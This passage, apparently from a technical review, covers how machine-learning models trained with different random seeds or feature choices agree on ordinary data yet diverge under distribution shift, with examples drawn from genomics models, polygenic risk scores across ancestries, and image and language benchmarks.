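Researchers also use trained models to find the molecules that drive a disease, and these findings can depend on the seed. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish influenza-infected lung cells from uninfected ones using measurements of proteins, fats and other small molecules. They ranked the molecules with *SHAP*, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs according to how much each contributes.

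Every run separated the held-out samples perfectly, but changing only the starting weights and dropout could move a molecule from the top of the ranking to below the middle. The runs also tended to disagree about the ten most important biological processes, so they were not just swapping molecules that do the same job in the cell.

Many different sets of molecules seem to predict infection about equally well, another example of Breiman's Rashomon effect. When Claborne and colleagues gave only the top 10% of molecules to a different kind of classifier, its average AUC was still at least 0.98. However, the dataset had only 60 samples, of which about 15 were held out, so perfect scores are weak evidence that the runs were equally accurate. Claborne and colleagues recommend calculating importance scores from several training runs and checking how much the scores vary.

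Importance scores aren't always this unstable. On reference DNA, the five Basenji2 runs tended to agree on which regions mattered for a gene's activity.

### Models pretrained on DNA alone

DNA language models learn by predicting hidden parts of a sequence, without laboratory measurements. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) tested whether such models depend more on the seed than models of English do. They trained five BERT networks on Wikipedia and ten on plant genomes. Five of the DNA networks divided the sequence into common fragments of varying length, and the other five into fixed six-letter blocks. All 15 had 90 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and the same amount of training. Within each group, the networks received the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

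| | English | DNA, varying fragments | DNA, six-letter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of predictions from a uniform guess | over 10 bits | about 3 bits | under 1 bit |
| Two runs give a token the same nearest neighbor | 75% | 42% | 37% |
| Overlap between two runs' ten nearest neighbors | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

A network certain of every hidden token would score log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits in the top row, so the DNA networks were often close to guessing. The other rows compare the lists of numbers that each network uses to represent its tokens. A token's nearest neighbor is the token with the most similar list.

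When Rochkoulets and colleagues compared the probabilities for all 4,096 tokens, two networks trained on DNA seemed to agree about as well as two trained on English. The DNA networks disagreed more only when the researchers compared just the most probable tokens. If thousands of tokens are almost equally likely, tiny differences between runs determine which ones rank highest. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect how hard DNA is to predict and may have little practical effect, but the study didn't test the networks on biological tasks.

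Rochkoulets and colleagues suggest that pretraining on DNA sequences alone may not be enough to produce generally useful models. But pretraining clearly helped in some of the experiments that Satter, Islam and Islam (2026) report in *Pruning DNA Sequence*. They fine-tuned a DNA model with 117 million parameters on two collections of biological tasks, with and without pretraining on many species. Pretraining raised the average score from 60.6 to 71.6 on one collection and from 47.1 to 69.8 on the other, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A smaller model that reads DNA one letter at a time gained less.

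### Training one model to imitate ten

Applying ten models to every variant in a genome takes ten times as much computation as applying one. *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation* (Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEGU, which compresses the ten into a single model. The developer trains ten "teacher" networks with different starting weights, then calculates the average and standard deviation of their predictions for each training sequence. A "student" network with the same architecture learns to predict both numbers. If the laboratory repeated each measurement at least three times, the student can also learn to predict how much the measurements vary.

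Running the student takes 90% less computation than running the ten teachers, although the developer still has to train them all. On a dataset of DNA that boosts gene activity in flies, DEGU with a quarter of the training data was about as accurate as ordinary training with all of it. The gains were smaller on some human data. Students trained from different starting weights also agreed more than ordinary networks did on which DNA letters were important.

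To test the students on unfamiliar DNA, Zhou and colleagues randomly mutated, rearranged or shuffled the test sequences. The students' predictions were closer to the average prediction of ten networks than those of ordinary networks were. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody had measured the activity of the altered sequences, and the students had learned to imitate such an average. Laboratory measurements of the effects of single-letter changes in four human regulatory regions provide a better test, and the students' predictions generally correlated with these more strongly than those of ordinary networks did. The researchers did not test DEGU on personal genomes, which differ from the reference genome at many positions.

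*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads a million DNA letters at once. AlphaGenome is also a student model, trained to reproduce the predictions of several teacher models, including their predictions for artificially mutated DNA. It matched or outperformed the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. When comparing design choices, the researchers usually trained each version with four random seeds and reported the average score and its spread. But runs with similar scores could still predict opposite directions of effect for a particular variant.

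AlphaGenome predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. For 17,675 variants linked to gene activity, the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.50, but only 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues ignored direction and compared sizes. They also set thresholds on the predicted effect above which the model gets the direction right for 80% or 90% of known variants. Applying such a threshold gives more reliable predictions for fewer variants.

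### When every run is wrong

Agreement between runs is only modest evidence that a prediction is correct. When all five Basenji2 runs predicted the same direction for a variant's effect on gene activity, they were right about 65% of the time. (Bajwa and colleagues report a similar figure for the accessibility tracks, but their published shares of 32% and 25% imply 56%.)

If the runs made independent errors, their agreement would be much stronger evidence that a prediction was correct. Five independent runs that were each correct on 60% of variants would all agree on only 9% of variants, but they would be correct on 88% of those. The actual runs agreed on 45% of variants and were correct far less often when they did, so they must share many of their errors.

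Bajwa and colleagues suggest that more varied training DNA might help where the runs are inconsistent, and that confident errors point to noise or bias in the training measurements. This distinction is much like the one between underspecification and structural failure. The peaks that all five runs missed had lower measured activity than the others, and the peaks that all five found tended to be close to the start of a gene.

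Uncertainty estimates based only on differences between models have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues used model disagreement alone to calculate ranges that should have contained 95% of the laboratory measurements, but the ranges contained far fewer. Adjusting the ranges with held-out measurements, a method known as conformal prediction, brought the share close to 95%. But the method's guarantee holds only if new data resemble the held-out data, and a biological shift can break that assumption.

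Yang (2026), in *Robust Machine Learning for Regulatory Sequence Modeling*, simulated such a shift by changing how strongly each motif affects activity. The network's squared error doubled, and the share of true values within its 90% ranges fell from 85% to 66%. These ranges came from one network's own estimate of noise, not from repeated runs. The evidence from real DNA is weaker because the network's error there was slightly larger than the error from always predicting the average.

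Reruns may also fail to reveal that a model has seen few examples of something. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) compared groups of ten retrained networks with two other methods: *Bayesian neural networks*, which learn a range of values for each weight, and *Monte Carlo dropout*, which repeats a prediction while randomly switching off parts of one network. In a cell-classification task, the researchers cut one cell type's training examples from 2,673 to 587. When the models predicted that type, the typical spread rose about 49-fold for the Bayesian networks but only 2.3-fold for the retrained ones, and it did not change for dropout.

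Saran and colleagues also applied models of protein binding, trained on human RNA, to coronavirus genomes. For each method, they set an uncertainty threshold that only 5% of human sequences exceeded. Among viral sequences, 26% exceeded it for the retrained networks, 35% for the Bayesian networks and 41% for dropout. Nobody has measured where these proteins bind to the viral genomes, so it isn't known how many of the predictions below the threshold were wrong. The Bayesian networks took longer to train and in some runs didn't reach the accuracy of the other methods.

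Training a model to imitate several teachers doesn't remove the errors they share either. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (2026) compared AlphaGenome's predictions with laboratory results for 166 variants, 29 of which changed the activity of a DNA fragment. AlphaGenome predicted an unusually large change in at least one track for 18 of those 29 (62%) and for 64 of the other 137 (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its predicted changes in gene activity distinguished the two groups no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52. The experiment tests those predictions only indirectly, because it measured short fragments, while AlphaGenome predicts the activity of genes in their normal place in the genome.

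## Polygenic scores tested on people of other ancestries

Genetic models can be equally accurate and still disagree even when they are much simpler than neural networks. A *polygenic score*, which estimates a person's inherited tendency toward a trait or disease, is just a weighted sum of genetic variants. At a typical variant, DNA comes in two versions, and each person carries zero, one or two copies of the version being counted. If xᵢ is a person's number of copies at variant i, then

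score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_N x_N.

The weights β come from a *genome-wide association study*, which tests variants across the genome for association with the trait. Most participants in these studies have had European ancestry, and the resulting scores tend to be less accurate for people of other ancestries.

### When one variant stands in for another

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighboring variants tend to occur together. This correlation, called *linkage disequilibrium*, varies in strength between populations with different histories.

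Suppose variant A raises eye pressure and its neighbor B does nothing. Scale both to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let β be the effect of A. If their correlation in the training population is r, a score that uses B instead of A gives it the weight βr. In a population where the correlation is r′, the average squared error from this substitution is

E[(βA − βrB)²] = β²(1 − 2rr′ + r²).

The table gives an invented example with r = 0.95 and r′ = 0.40.

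| | Training population | Other population |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between A and B | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Error if the score uses A | 0 | 0 |
| Error if the score uses B | 0.10β² | 1.14β² |
| Error if the score uses neither | β² | β² |

In the training population, B predicts the trait almost as well as A. One variant usually explains only a tiny part of a trait, so ordinary test data will hardly reveal which of the two the score uses. In the other population, using B gives worse predictions than using neither variant, which happens whenever r′ is less than half of r.

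### A thousand scores for eye pressure

D'Amour and colleagues used this ambiguity to build 1,000 scores for the fluid pressure inside the eye, which doctors use to assess glaucoma risk. Their data came from the UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 volunteers. They found 4,054 variants associated with eye pressure and used PLINK, a standard genetics program, to group them into 129 clusters of correlated neighbors.

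Each score used one variant from every cluster, and each model combined these variants with age, sex and body mass index (BMI). One score used the *index variants*, which PLINK selects as the best representative of each cluster. For the other 999, the researchers picked one variant from each cluster at random. They fitted all the models to 82,309 people they classed as British, then tested them on 9,662 other British people and 14,898 "non-British" participants.

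In the British test set, all 1,000 models had similar errors, and the model that used the index variants did slightly better than the rest. In the non-British set, the errors varied far more, and the index variants had no advantage. The Spearman correlation between a model's errors in the two sets was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20). The non-British set is larger, so a small sample can't explain the wider spread of its errors.

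This experiment varied the input features rather than the random seed. For a given set of variants, this kind of linear regression has a single best solution, so a developer who reran the standard pipeline 1,000 times would get practically the same score each time and miss the problem.

The variants within a cluster were also not fully interchangeable. PLINK grouped variants whose squared correlation with the index variant was at least 0.5. Two variants that barely meet this threshold can be uncorrelated with each other. This may help explain why the index variants did slightly better among British people.

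Some of the spread in the non-British set may come from errors in the average level of the predictions. In *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations*, Duncan, Shen and colleagues (2019) calculated height scores for people from around the world and found that the distribution of scores in each population could change dramatically depending on how strictly they removed correlated variants and which population's correlations they used. If a score is too high for a whole group, its squared error rises even if it ranks the group's members well. A developer could correct this by adjusting the model's constant term for that group. The error measure in the eye-pressure experiment doesn't distinguish this kind of mistake from poor ranking.

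### Published scores disagree about individuals

Researchers would not normally choose variants at random, so the 999 random scores may exaggerate how much scores disagree in practice. Clifton, Collister and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank*, compared two published scores for each of three diseases. They included only White British participants, so the disagreement they found does not depend on a change of ancestry.

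| | Breast cancer | Hypertension | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants in the older and newer scores | 313 and 118,388 | 267 and 884 | 57 and 39 |
| AUC of models with age and sex | 0.64 and 0.64 | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Correlation between the scores | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Share of the older score's top 1% also in the newer score's top 1% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 22.7% |

Of the 1,715 women in the top 1% for breast cancer risk on the older score, only 396 were also in the top 1% on the newer one, and more than 50 were in its bottom 60%. Both scores were based largely on the same genetic data, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how their developers selected and weighted the variants.

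The small overlap is about what the correlation implies. If two scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65, about 22% of the people in the top 1% on one score are also in the top 1% on the other. Scores with similar AUCs can still disagree considerably when they are weak predictors, as these are. Without age and sex, their AUCs ranged from only 0.55 to 0.64.

Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, calculated 48 scores for 171,095 participants in All of Us, a US research program. Of these participants, 58.7% were genetically most similar to a European reference population and 20.8% to an African one. The researchers classed 46 of the scores as practically equivalent, yet 20% of participants were in the top 5% of risk on at least one score and the bottom 5% on another.

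That 20% depends heavily on the number of scores. With 46 unrelated scores, about 82% of people would be in both extremes. The *intraclass correlation* is a better summary because it doesn't automatically change as scores are added. It is 1 if all the scores place a given person at the same risk percentile, and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. For these scores it was 0.373. If 46 normally distributed scores agreed to this extent, about 16% of people would be in both extremes, which is close to the observed 20%.

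Abramowitz and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.02 in AUC and in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). The Brier tolerance was so generous that a model with no information about individuals would have met it. About 10.3% of participants had heart disease, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 10.3% would have a Brier score of 0.092. That is within 0.02 of the best model's score of 0.0825, reported in an earlier version of the study, *Population Performance and Individual Agreement of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*.

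The AUC criterion was also lenient, because every model included age and sex. An increase of one standard deviation in a score multiplied the odds of disease by 1.10 to 1.46, depending on the score. Without age and sex, scores with those two odds ratios would have AUCs of roughly 0.53 and 0.61, a gap four times the allowed margin. The earlier version also reports results for narrower margins.

| Allowed difference | Scores within it | Intraclass correlation |
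|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 0.56 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.73 |

Much of the disagreement came from including weaker scores, but a substantial part remained under the strictest margin. Agreement among the last five scores may be overstated, because two studies produced four of them, two each.

*Advancing Clinical Implementation of Cardiovascular Polygenic Risk Scores Through Patient-Level Robustness Assessment* (2026) examines whether these scores disagree because each contains different useful information. Among 16 practically equivalent scores in a cohort of 4,137 people, a typical person's risk varied by ±18 percentile points. The scores disagreed no more than expected if each measured the same underlying risk with its own errors, and nearly all their predictive power came from what they had in common. But when the researchers added the scores to a clinical risk calculator,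 54.6% of people were at low risk under one model and high risk under another.

If the errors of different polygenic scores are largely separate, combining the scores should cancel some of them. *Precision Medicine in Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* combines two multi-ancestry heart-disease scores with scores for related risk factors, partly for this reason. Shared errors would remain, such as those caused by a lack of training data for some ancestries.

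### Three causes of poor transfer

A polygenic score can lose accuracy in a new population because the training data did not determine which variants to use, because the genetics or environment differ, or because the training data included too few people like those in the new population. Only the first cause is underspecification, while the other two can reduce the accuracy of every score.

The eye-pressure experiment shows signs of both underspecification and a more general loss of accuracy. In the non-British set, errors varied more from one genetic model to another, and the genetic models' average advantage over a model with only age, sex and BMI shrank. Differences in linkage disequilibrium can also contribute to the general loss, because every score relies on a stand-in if the variant that affects eye pressure is missing from the data.

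A real difference between populations may simply be in how common a variant is. A variant with effect β per copy and frequency p typically contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of a trait. If its frequency is 30% in one population and 5% in another, it contributes less than a quarter as much in the second, even if its effect per copy is the same.

A score's accuracy also varies with age and living conditions. Hui, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Risk factors affecting polygenic score performance across diverse cohorts*, tested a score for BMI on 491,111 people of European ancestry and 21,612 of African ancestry. In the UK Biobank's European-ancestry group, the score explained 7.6% of the variation in BMI overall. It explained about 9% among the fifth of people who exercised least and the fifth who drank least alcohol, but only about 5% to 7% among those who exercised or drank most. Hui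 and colleagues describe such differences as comparable to those between ancestries. Their fitted trend implies that the score explains less variation among 80-year-olds of European ancestry than among people of African ancestry under 25.

However, a score can explain a larger share of the variation and still make larger errors. The score explained 8.8% of the variation in BMI among the youngest fifth of UK Biobank participants and 6.6% among the oldest, yet its average squared error was larger for the youngest (0.027 against 0.022, on a logarithmic scale) because BMI varied more among younger people. A stress test across ancestries should therefore report the size of the errors as well as the share of variation explained.

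Duncan and colleagues reviewed 733 studies of polygenic scores published from 2008 to 2017 and found that 67% included only people of European ancestry, while 3.8% concerned African, Latino or Indigenous peoples. In 26 studies that allowed a direct comparison, the median effect of a score in African-ancestry samples was 42% of its effect in matched European-ancestry samples. It was 60% in South Asian samples and 95% in East Asian samples, though neither figure was significantly below 100%. These comparisons measure the total loss from all three causes.

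### What newer methods change

Data from several populations can reduce underspecification as well as fill gaps in the training set. In the two-variant example, the variance of an estimate of A's effect, separate from B's, is proportional to 1/(1 − r²). This is about 10.3 in the first population, where the correlation r is 0.95, and 1.2 in the second, where it is 0.40. If A has the same effect in both populations, each participant from the second therefore provides nearly nine times as much information about which variant matters as one from the first.

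One current method that uses such data, PRS-CSx, accounts for each population's own linkage disequilibrium and lets a variant's effect differ between populations. Another, PolyPred, gives more weight to variants that are likely to affect the trait themselves, so it relies less on variants whose correlation with the causal ones can differ between populations.

In *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction*, Momin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven polygenic scoring methods on five traits. They trained on up to 258,792 white British people, adding results from Japan for some methods, and tested the scores on other Europeans, South Asians and Africans in the UK Biobank. PRS-CSx and the older GBLUP did best for height and BMI, which depend on very many variants. PolyPred and PRSice, which selects variants by statistical significance, did best for cholesterol. The loss of accuracy across ancestries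 also varied by trait, so no single percentage can describe how much of it these methods recover.

Accuracy could improve if the scores used only variants whose estimated effects had the same direction in the British and Japanese data. About 55% of the variants did for BMI and 52% for cholesterol, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most of the millions of variants probably have effects too small to estimate reliably, so these percentages don't show that real effects usually differ in direction.

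Multi-ancestry scores also did better in *Polygenic prediction of coronary heart disease among 130,000 Mexican adults*, which tested eight published scores on 133,207 people. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of heart disease by 1.05 for the weakest score and 1.29 for the strongest. This range shows how much the choice of score matters in Mexico City, but it doesn't measure underspecification, because the researchers did not select scores that were equally accurate in their training populations.

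Momin and colleagues ran each method with its default settings, so they compared different methods, not equally good scores from one method. Studies of the spread among scores, such as those for heart disease, have mostly measured how much the scores disagree about individuals within a cohort. But Abramowitz and colleagues repeated their analysis separately in the African and European groups, and different sets of scores met the equivalence margin in each. A researcher could test whether a newer method reduces underspecification by using it to build many scores that are equally accurate in one population and measuring how widely their accuracy varies in another.

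### Ancestry as a continuum

D'Amour and colleagues placed each person along the ten main axes of genetic variation in the data, measured the distance to the median of those who described themselves as British, and counted anyone within a fixed cutoff as British. The cutoff doesn't mark a natural boundary, since two people on opposite sides of it could be more alike genetically than two people on the same side.

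The non-British group also mixes ancestries. In Momin and colleagues' UK Biobank sample, 68% of the people tested were other Europeans and 16% were African. If D'Amour and colleagues' non-British set had a similar makeup, a difference between two scores that affected only people of African ancestry would be about a sixth as large in the overall error as in that group. The overall error would mostly reflect other Europeans, who are genetically closer to the training population.

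Finer categories help only up to a point. Abramowitz and colleagues assigned each participant to the most similar of six reference groups, but many people have ancestors from several of them. In the Mexican study, Indigenous American ancestry averaged 67%, but individual proportions can differ widely from such an average. Different stretches of one person's DNA can also come from different populations, so a stand-in variant may work well in one part of the genome and badly in another. Duncan and colleagues note that there is no clear way to divide groups with mixed ancestry.

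A developer can avoid choosing a cutoff between groups by plotting each score's error against genetic distance from the training population. D'Amour and colleagues had already calculated a suitable distance for every participant. Plotting all 1,000 scores would show whether they diverge gradually or only among the most distant participants. But two people can be equally far from the British median in different directions, so the plot should also distinguish the main axes of genetic variation. Age and other factors that affect accuracy need to be comparable across distances, or their effects could be mistaken for effects of ancestry.

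## Whether ordinary accuracy predicts stress-test results

Among the 1,000 eye-pressure scores, accuracy for British people barely predicted accuracy for others. Other experiments have found a close link between ordinary and shifted accuracy, and both results can occur with the same pair of test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs that researchers gathered by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared 219 different models on the two sets and found an R² of 0.996, meaning that a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Jordan trained one network 1,000 times and found an R² below 0.01 on the same two sets.

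### Different models on one line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. The points lay closest to a straight line after a *probit transformation*, Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line then has the form

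Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a = 0.842 and b = −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy should therefore score about 81% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 95% should score about 88%. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data only moved it along the line. R² was also above 0.98 for CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog and for satellite images from later years.

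Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which each of two classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. A shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread and the distance between them. With many input dimensions, the random movement hardly affects a given linear classifier, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. The other changes multiply every classifier's transformed accuracy by the same factor, so the transformed accuracies before and after the shift fall on a line. The line can disappear if someone chooses the shift to harm particular models, as in the random-feature example, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds.

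An experiment with noisy CIFAR-10 images supports the point about shape. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent at each pixel, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

The linear trend also didn't hold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test how well models detect breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, so the random seed can't be its only cause.

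### Weak correlations among reruns

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports much weaker correlations between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on other tests among models from the same pipeline. The table gives the Spearman correlations for 100 BERT models, 50 ResNet-50 networks and 30 BiT networks.

| Models and test | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
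|---|---|---|
| BERT, antonyms | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| BERT, HANS | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| BERT, numerical reasoning | 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.38 |
| BERT, spelling errors, same genres | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.56 |
| BERT, spelling errors, other genres | 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.47 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.71 |
| BERT, ordinary pairs from other genres | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 |

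On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, every interval for the correlation included zero. This is only weak evidence that there is no relationship, because the measured correlation would have to exceed about 0.28 with 50 networks, or 0.36 with 30, for the interval to exclude zero.

The bottom row of the table shows that accuracy on one set of ordinary sentence pairs hardly predicted accuracy on another set from other genres, which also contained no traps. A low correlation with HANS therefore doesn't by itself show that resisting shortcuts is a separate ability from ordinary language understanding.

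### How noise and a narrow range hide a link

Random error in either test weakens the observed correlation. If the errors in the two tests are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ is the share of the variance in ordinary scores that reflects real differences between models, and r₂ is the same share for the stress test. For Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, √r₁ is 0.033/0.149 ≈ 0.22, which caps the correlation even if the true link is perfect.

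The same calculation explains most of the contrast on ImageNet-V2. For Jordan's 1,000 networks, the standard deviation on the original ImageNet test set was 0.034 points for true accuracy and 0.118 for measured accuracy, a ratio of 0.29. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images, so its accuracy measurements are noisier. If its images are individually about as noisy as the original ones, the corresponding ratio is about 0.27. Even if true accuracies on the two test sets were perfectly correlated, measured accuracies would then have a correlation of only 0.29 × 0.27 ≈ 0.08, or an R² of about 0.006. The observed R² of less than 0.01 is therefore compatible with either a perfect correlation between true accuracies or no correlation at all.

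The limit differs between pipelines. For BiT's ordinary scores to have a correlation of 0.47 with its ObjectNet scores, at least 0.47² ≈ 22% of the variance in the ordinary scores would have to come from real differences between networks. The permutation test detected no such differences, but with only 30 networks it could easily have missed them.

Noise is only part of the explanation. Suppose shifted accuracy rises one point for every point of ordinary accuracy, and other differences between models add variation with a standard deviation of one point. The table applies this rule to two invented sets of models.

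| | Different architectures | Reruns of one pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true ordinary accuracy | 5 points | 0.033 points |
| Correlation with no test-set noise | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with noise of 0.145 points in the ordinary test | 0.98 | 0.007 |

Among different architectures, differences in ordinary accuracy are much larger than the variation in shifted accuracy that ordinary accuracy doesn't explain, so a line relating the two fits well. Among reruns, differences in ordinary accuracy are so small that the unexplained variation dominates even with perfect measurement. A developer can therefore see both the good fit and the weak correlations even if ordinary accuracy affects shifted accuracy in the same way in both cases.

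### What remains unpredictable

The noise limit weakens the inference that ordinary and stress-test performance depend on unrelated abilities. But a developer who picks the rerun with the best ordinary score is still choosing largely by luck, and using a larger test set to fix this is rarely practical. Raising the limit from 0.22 to 0.9 for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks would take more than 800,000 test images instead of 10,000.

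Noise in the ordinary test also cannot explain the spread in stress-test results. McCoy and colleagues' runs differed by 1.2 points on ordinary sentence pairs and by 66 points on subject-object swaps. If ordinary accuracy determined accuracy on the swaps, each extra point of ordinary accuracy would have to raise accuracy on the swaps by about 55 points.

Correlations between different stress tests are more informative, because the runs differ on many of them. In D'Amour and colleagues' BERT experiment, accuracy on spelling errors in one set of genres correlated at 0.8 with accuracy on spelling errors in the other. The two versions of the antonym test also correlated at 0.8. Reruns can therefore show a strong correlation when two tests measure the same ability. But HANS correlated at only −0.1 to 0.2 with the other stress tests, which suggests that resistance to its shortcuts is largely separate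 from resistance to spelling errors or misleading antonyms.

Jordan's image networks show the same pattern. The strongest correlation, with an R² of 0.14, was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, two shifted sets that both contain many sketch-like images. Between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, R² was 0.001, even though true accuracy on both sets varied between runs.

The sketch results also suggest that the true correlation with ordinary accuracy is far from perfect. The measured correlation was below 0.1, but noise in the ordinary test would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.29. Dividing 0.1 by 0.29 gives an upper limit of about 0.35 for the true correlation, or slightly higher after allowing for noise in the sketch scores. This limit is rough because even 1,000 runs don't measure the spread of true ordinary accuracy precisely.

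### When higher ordinary accuracy means lower shifted accuracy

Sometimes choosing the model with the best ordinary score is worse than choosing at random. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) began with ten networks that had already learned the Camelyon17 task and differed only in their pretraining seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and training for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

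At similar ordinary accuracy, the ten networks differed in their accuracy at the new hospital, as underspecification would predict. Within nearly every network, though, the retraining seed mattered little, and when changing the length of training raised ordinary accuracy, it tended to lower accuracy at the new hospital. These changes in ordinary accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a wider range of ordinary accuracy and clearly showed that, as it increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

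Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such trends because of the models they sampled. When Teney's team kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical line, with similar ordinary accuracy and very different shifted accuracy.

They call the cause *misspecification*, which is close to what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. A cue that helps on the training distribution hurts on the new one, so the training objective favors the wrong model. They found inverse correlations between ordinary and shifted accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. On the waterbird photographs, for example, the point in training with the highest ordinary accuracy was often a poor choice for shifted accuracy. A developer who uses ordinary accuracy to decide when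 to stop training could therefore discard the most robust version of a model.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) show that noisy data combined with *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy negative. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's shifted error under these conditions. Shortcut features can contribute by overshadowing more complex features that matter, which leaves the model with more nuisance features to respond to. Real medical data often contain both mislabeled cases and irrelevant details, so a correlation found on clean benchmark images may not hold in a hospital.

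### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

Checking whether the line holds normally requires labeled data from the new source, but Baek and colleagues found a way to check without labels. They measured *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, on both ordinary and shifted data. Agreements lay on a line when accuracies did, but not otherwise, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17, neither accuracies nor agreements lay on a line (R² of 0.26 and 0.23, respectively).

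A developer can therefore fit a and b to the agreements and use them to convert ordinary accuracy into an estimate of shifted accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network with 95% ordinary accuracy, it predicts a shifted accuracy of 88.6%, close to the 87.9% predicted by the accuracy line.

This simple method gives the same estimate to all models with the same ordinary accuracy, so it can't rank an equally accurate set. Baek and colleagues also propose a version that uses each model's own agreements. For two models f and g, let A̅ and A̅′ be the averages of their transformed ordinary and shifted accuracies, and let G and G′ be their transformed agreements on ordinary and shifted data. If everything lies on the line, then

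A̅′ = G′ + a × (A̅ − G).

With at least three models, a developer can combine these equations for all pairs and solve for each model's accuracy on the shifted data. The average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points across eight shifts where the linear relationship held, and was about 5 points on Camelyon17 and a set of wildlife photographs, where it didn't.

This version has a weakness when applied to reruns. If all the runs have the same ordinary accuracy and agree equally often on ordinary data, A̅ and G are the same for every pair, so only agreement on shifted data affects the ranking, and the runs that agree most with the others get the highest estimates. On HANS, where most runs misclassified the subject-object swaps, a run that got many of them right would agree less with the rest and receive a lower estimate. A set of reruns may also cover too narrow a range to determine the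 line. Baek and colleagues show that saved versions from different points in a single training run can provide the necessary range.

The agreement line matched the accuracy line only for neural networks, and the main experiments used image classifiers. These experiments give little evidence about fine-tuned copies of a single *foundation model*, a large pretrained network that developers adapt to many tasks. Such copies may share errors that raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

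### Similar pretraining, different results after fine-tuning

The loss at the end of pretraining is another ordinary score that developers use to judge a model. Yang and Park tested how well this loss predicts what a model can learn later. They pretrained 278 small transformers with different seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified each city by a code and never gave its coordinates, so a model could learn where the cities lay only from these statements.

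Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test mixed cities from the two groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees, which guessing achieves 6% of the time.

The models' final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but their best stress-test accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most models did well on new ordinary examples, with a median accuracy of 0.89, whether or not they could handle mixed groups. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to have better stress-test accuracy (correlation −0.41), but only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 best on the stress test, and 27 chosen at random would include one or two of those 15.

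Small differences in loss don't explain the spread. When the researchers fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each had reached the same loss, stress-test accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

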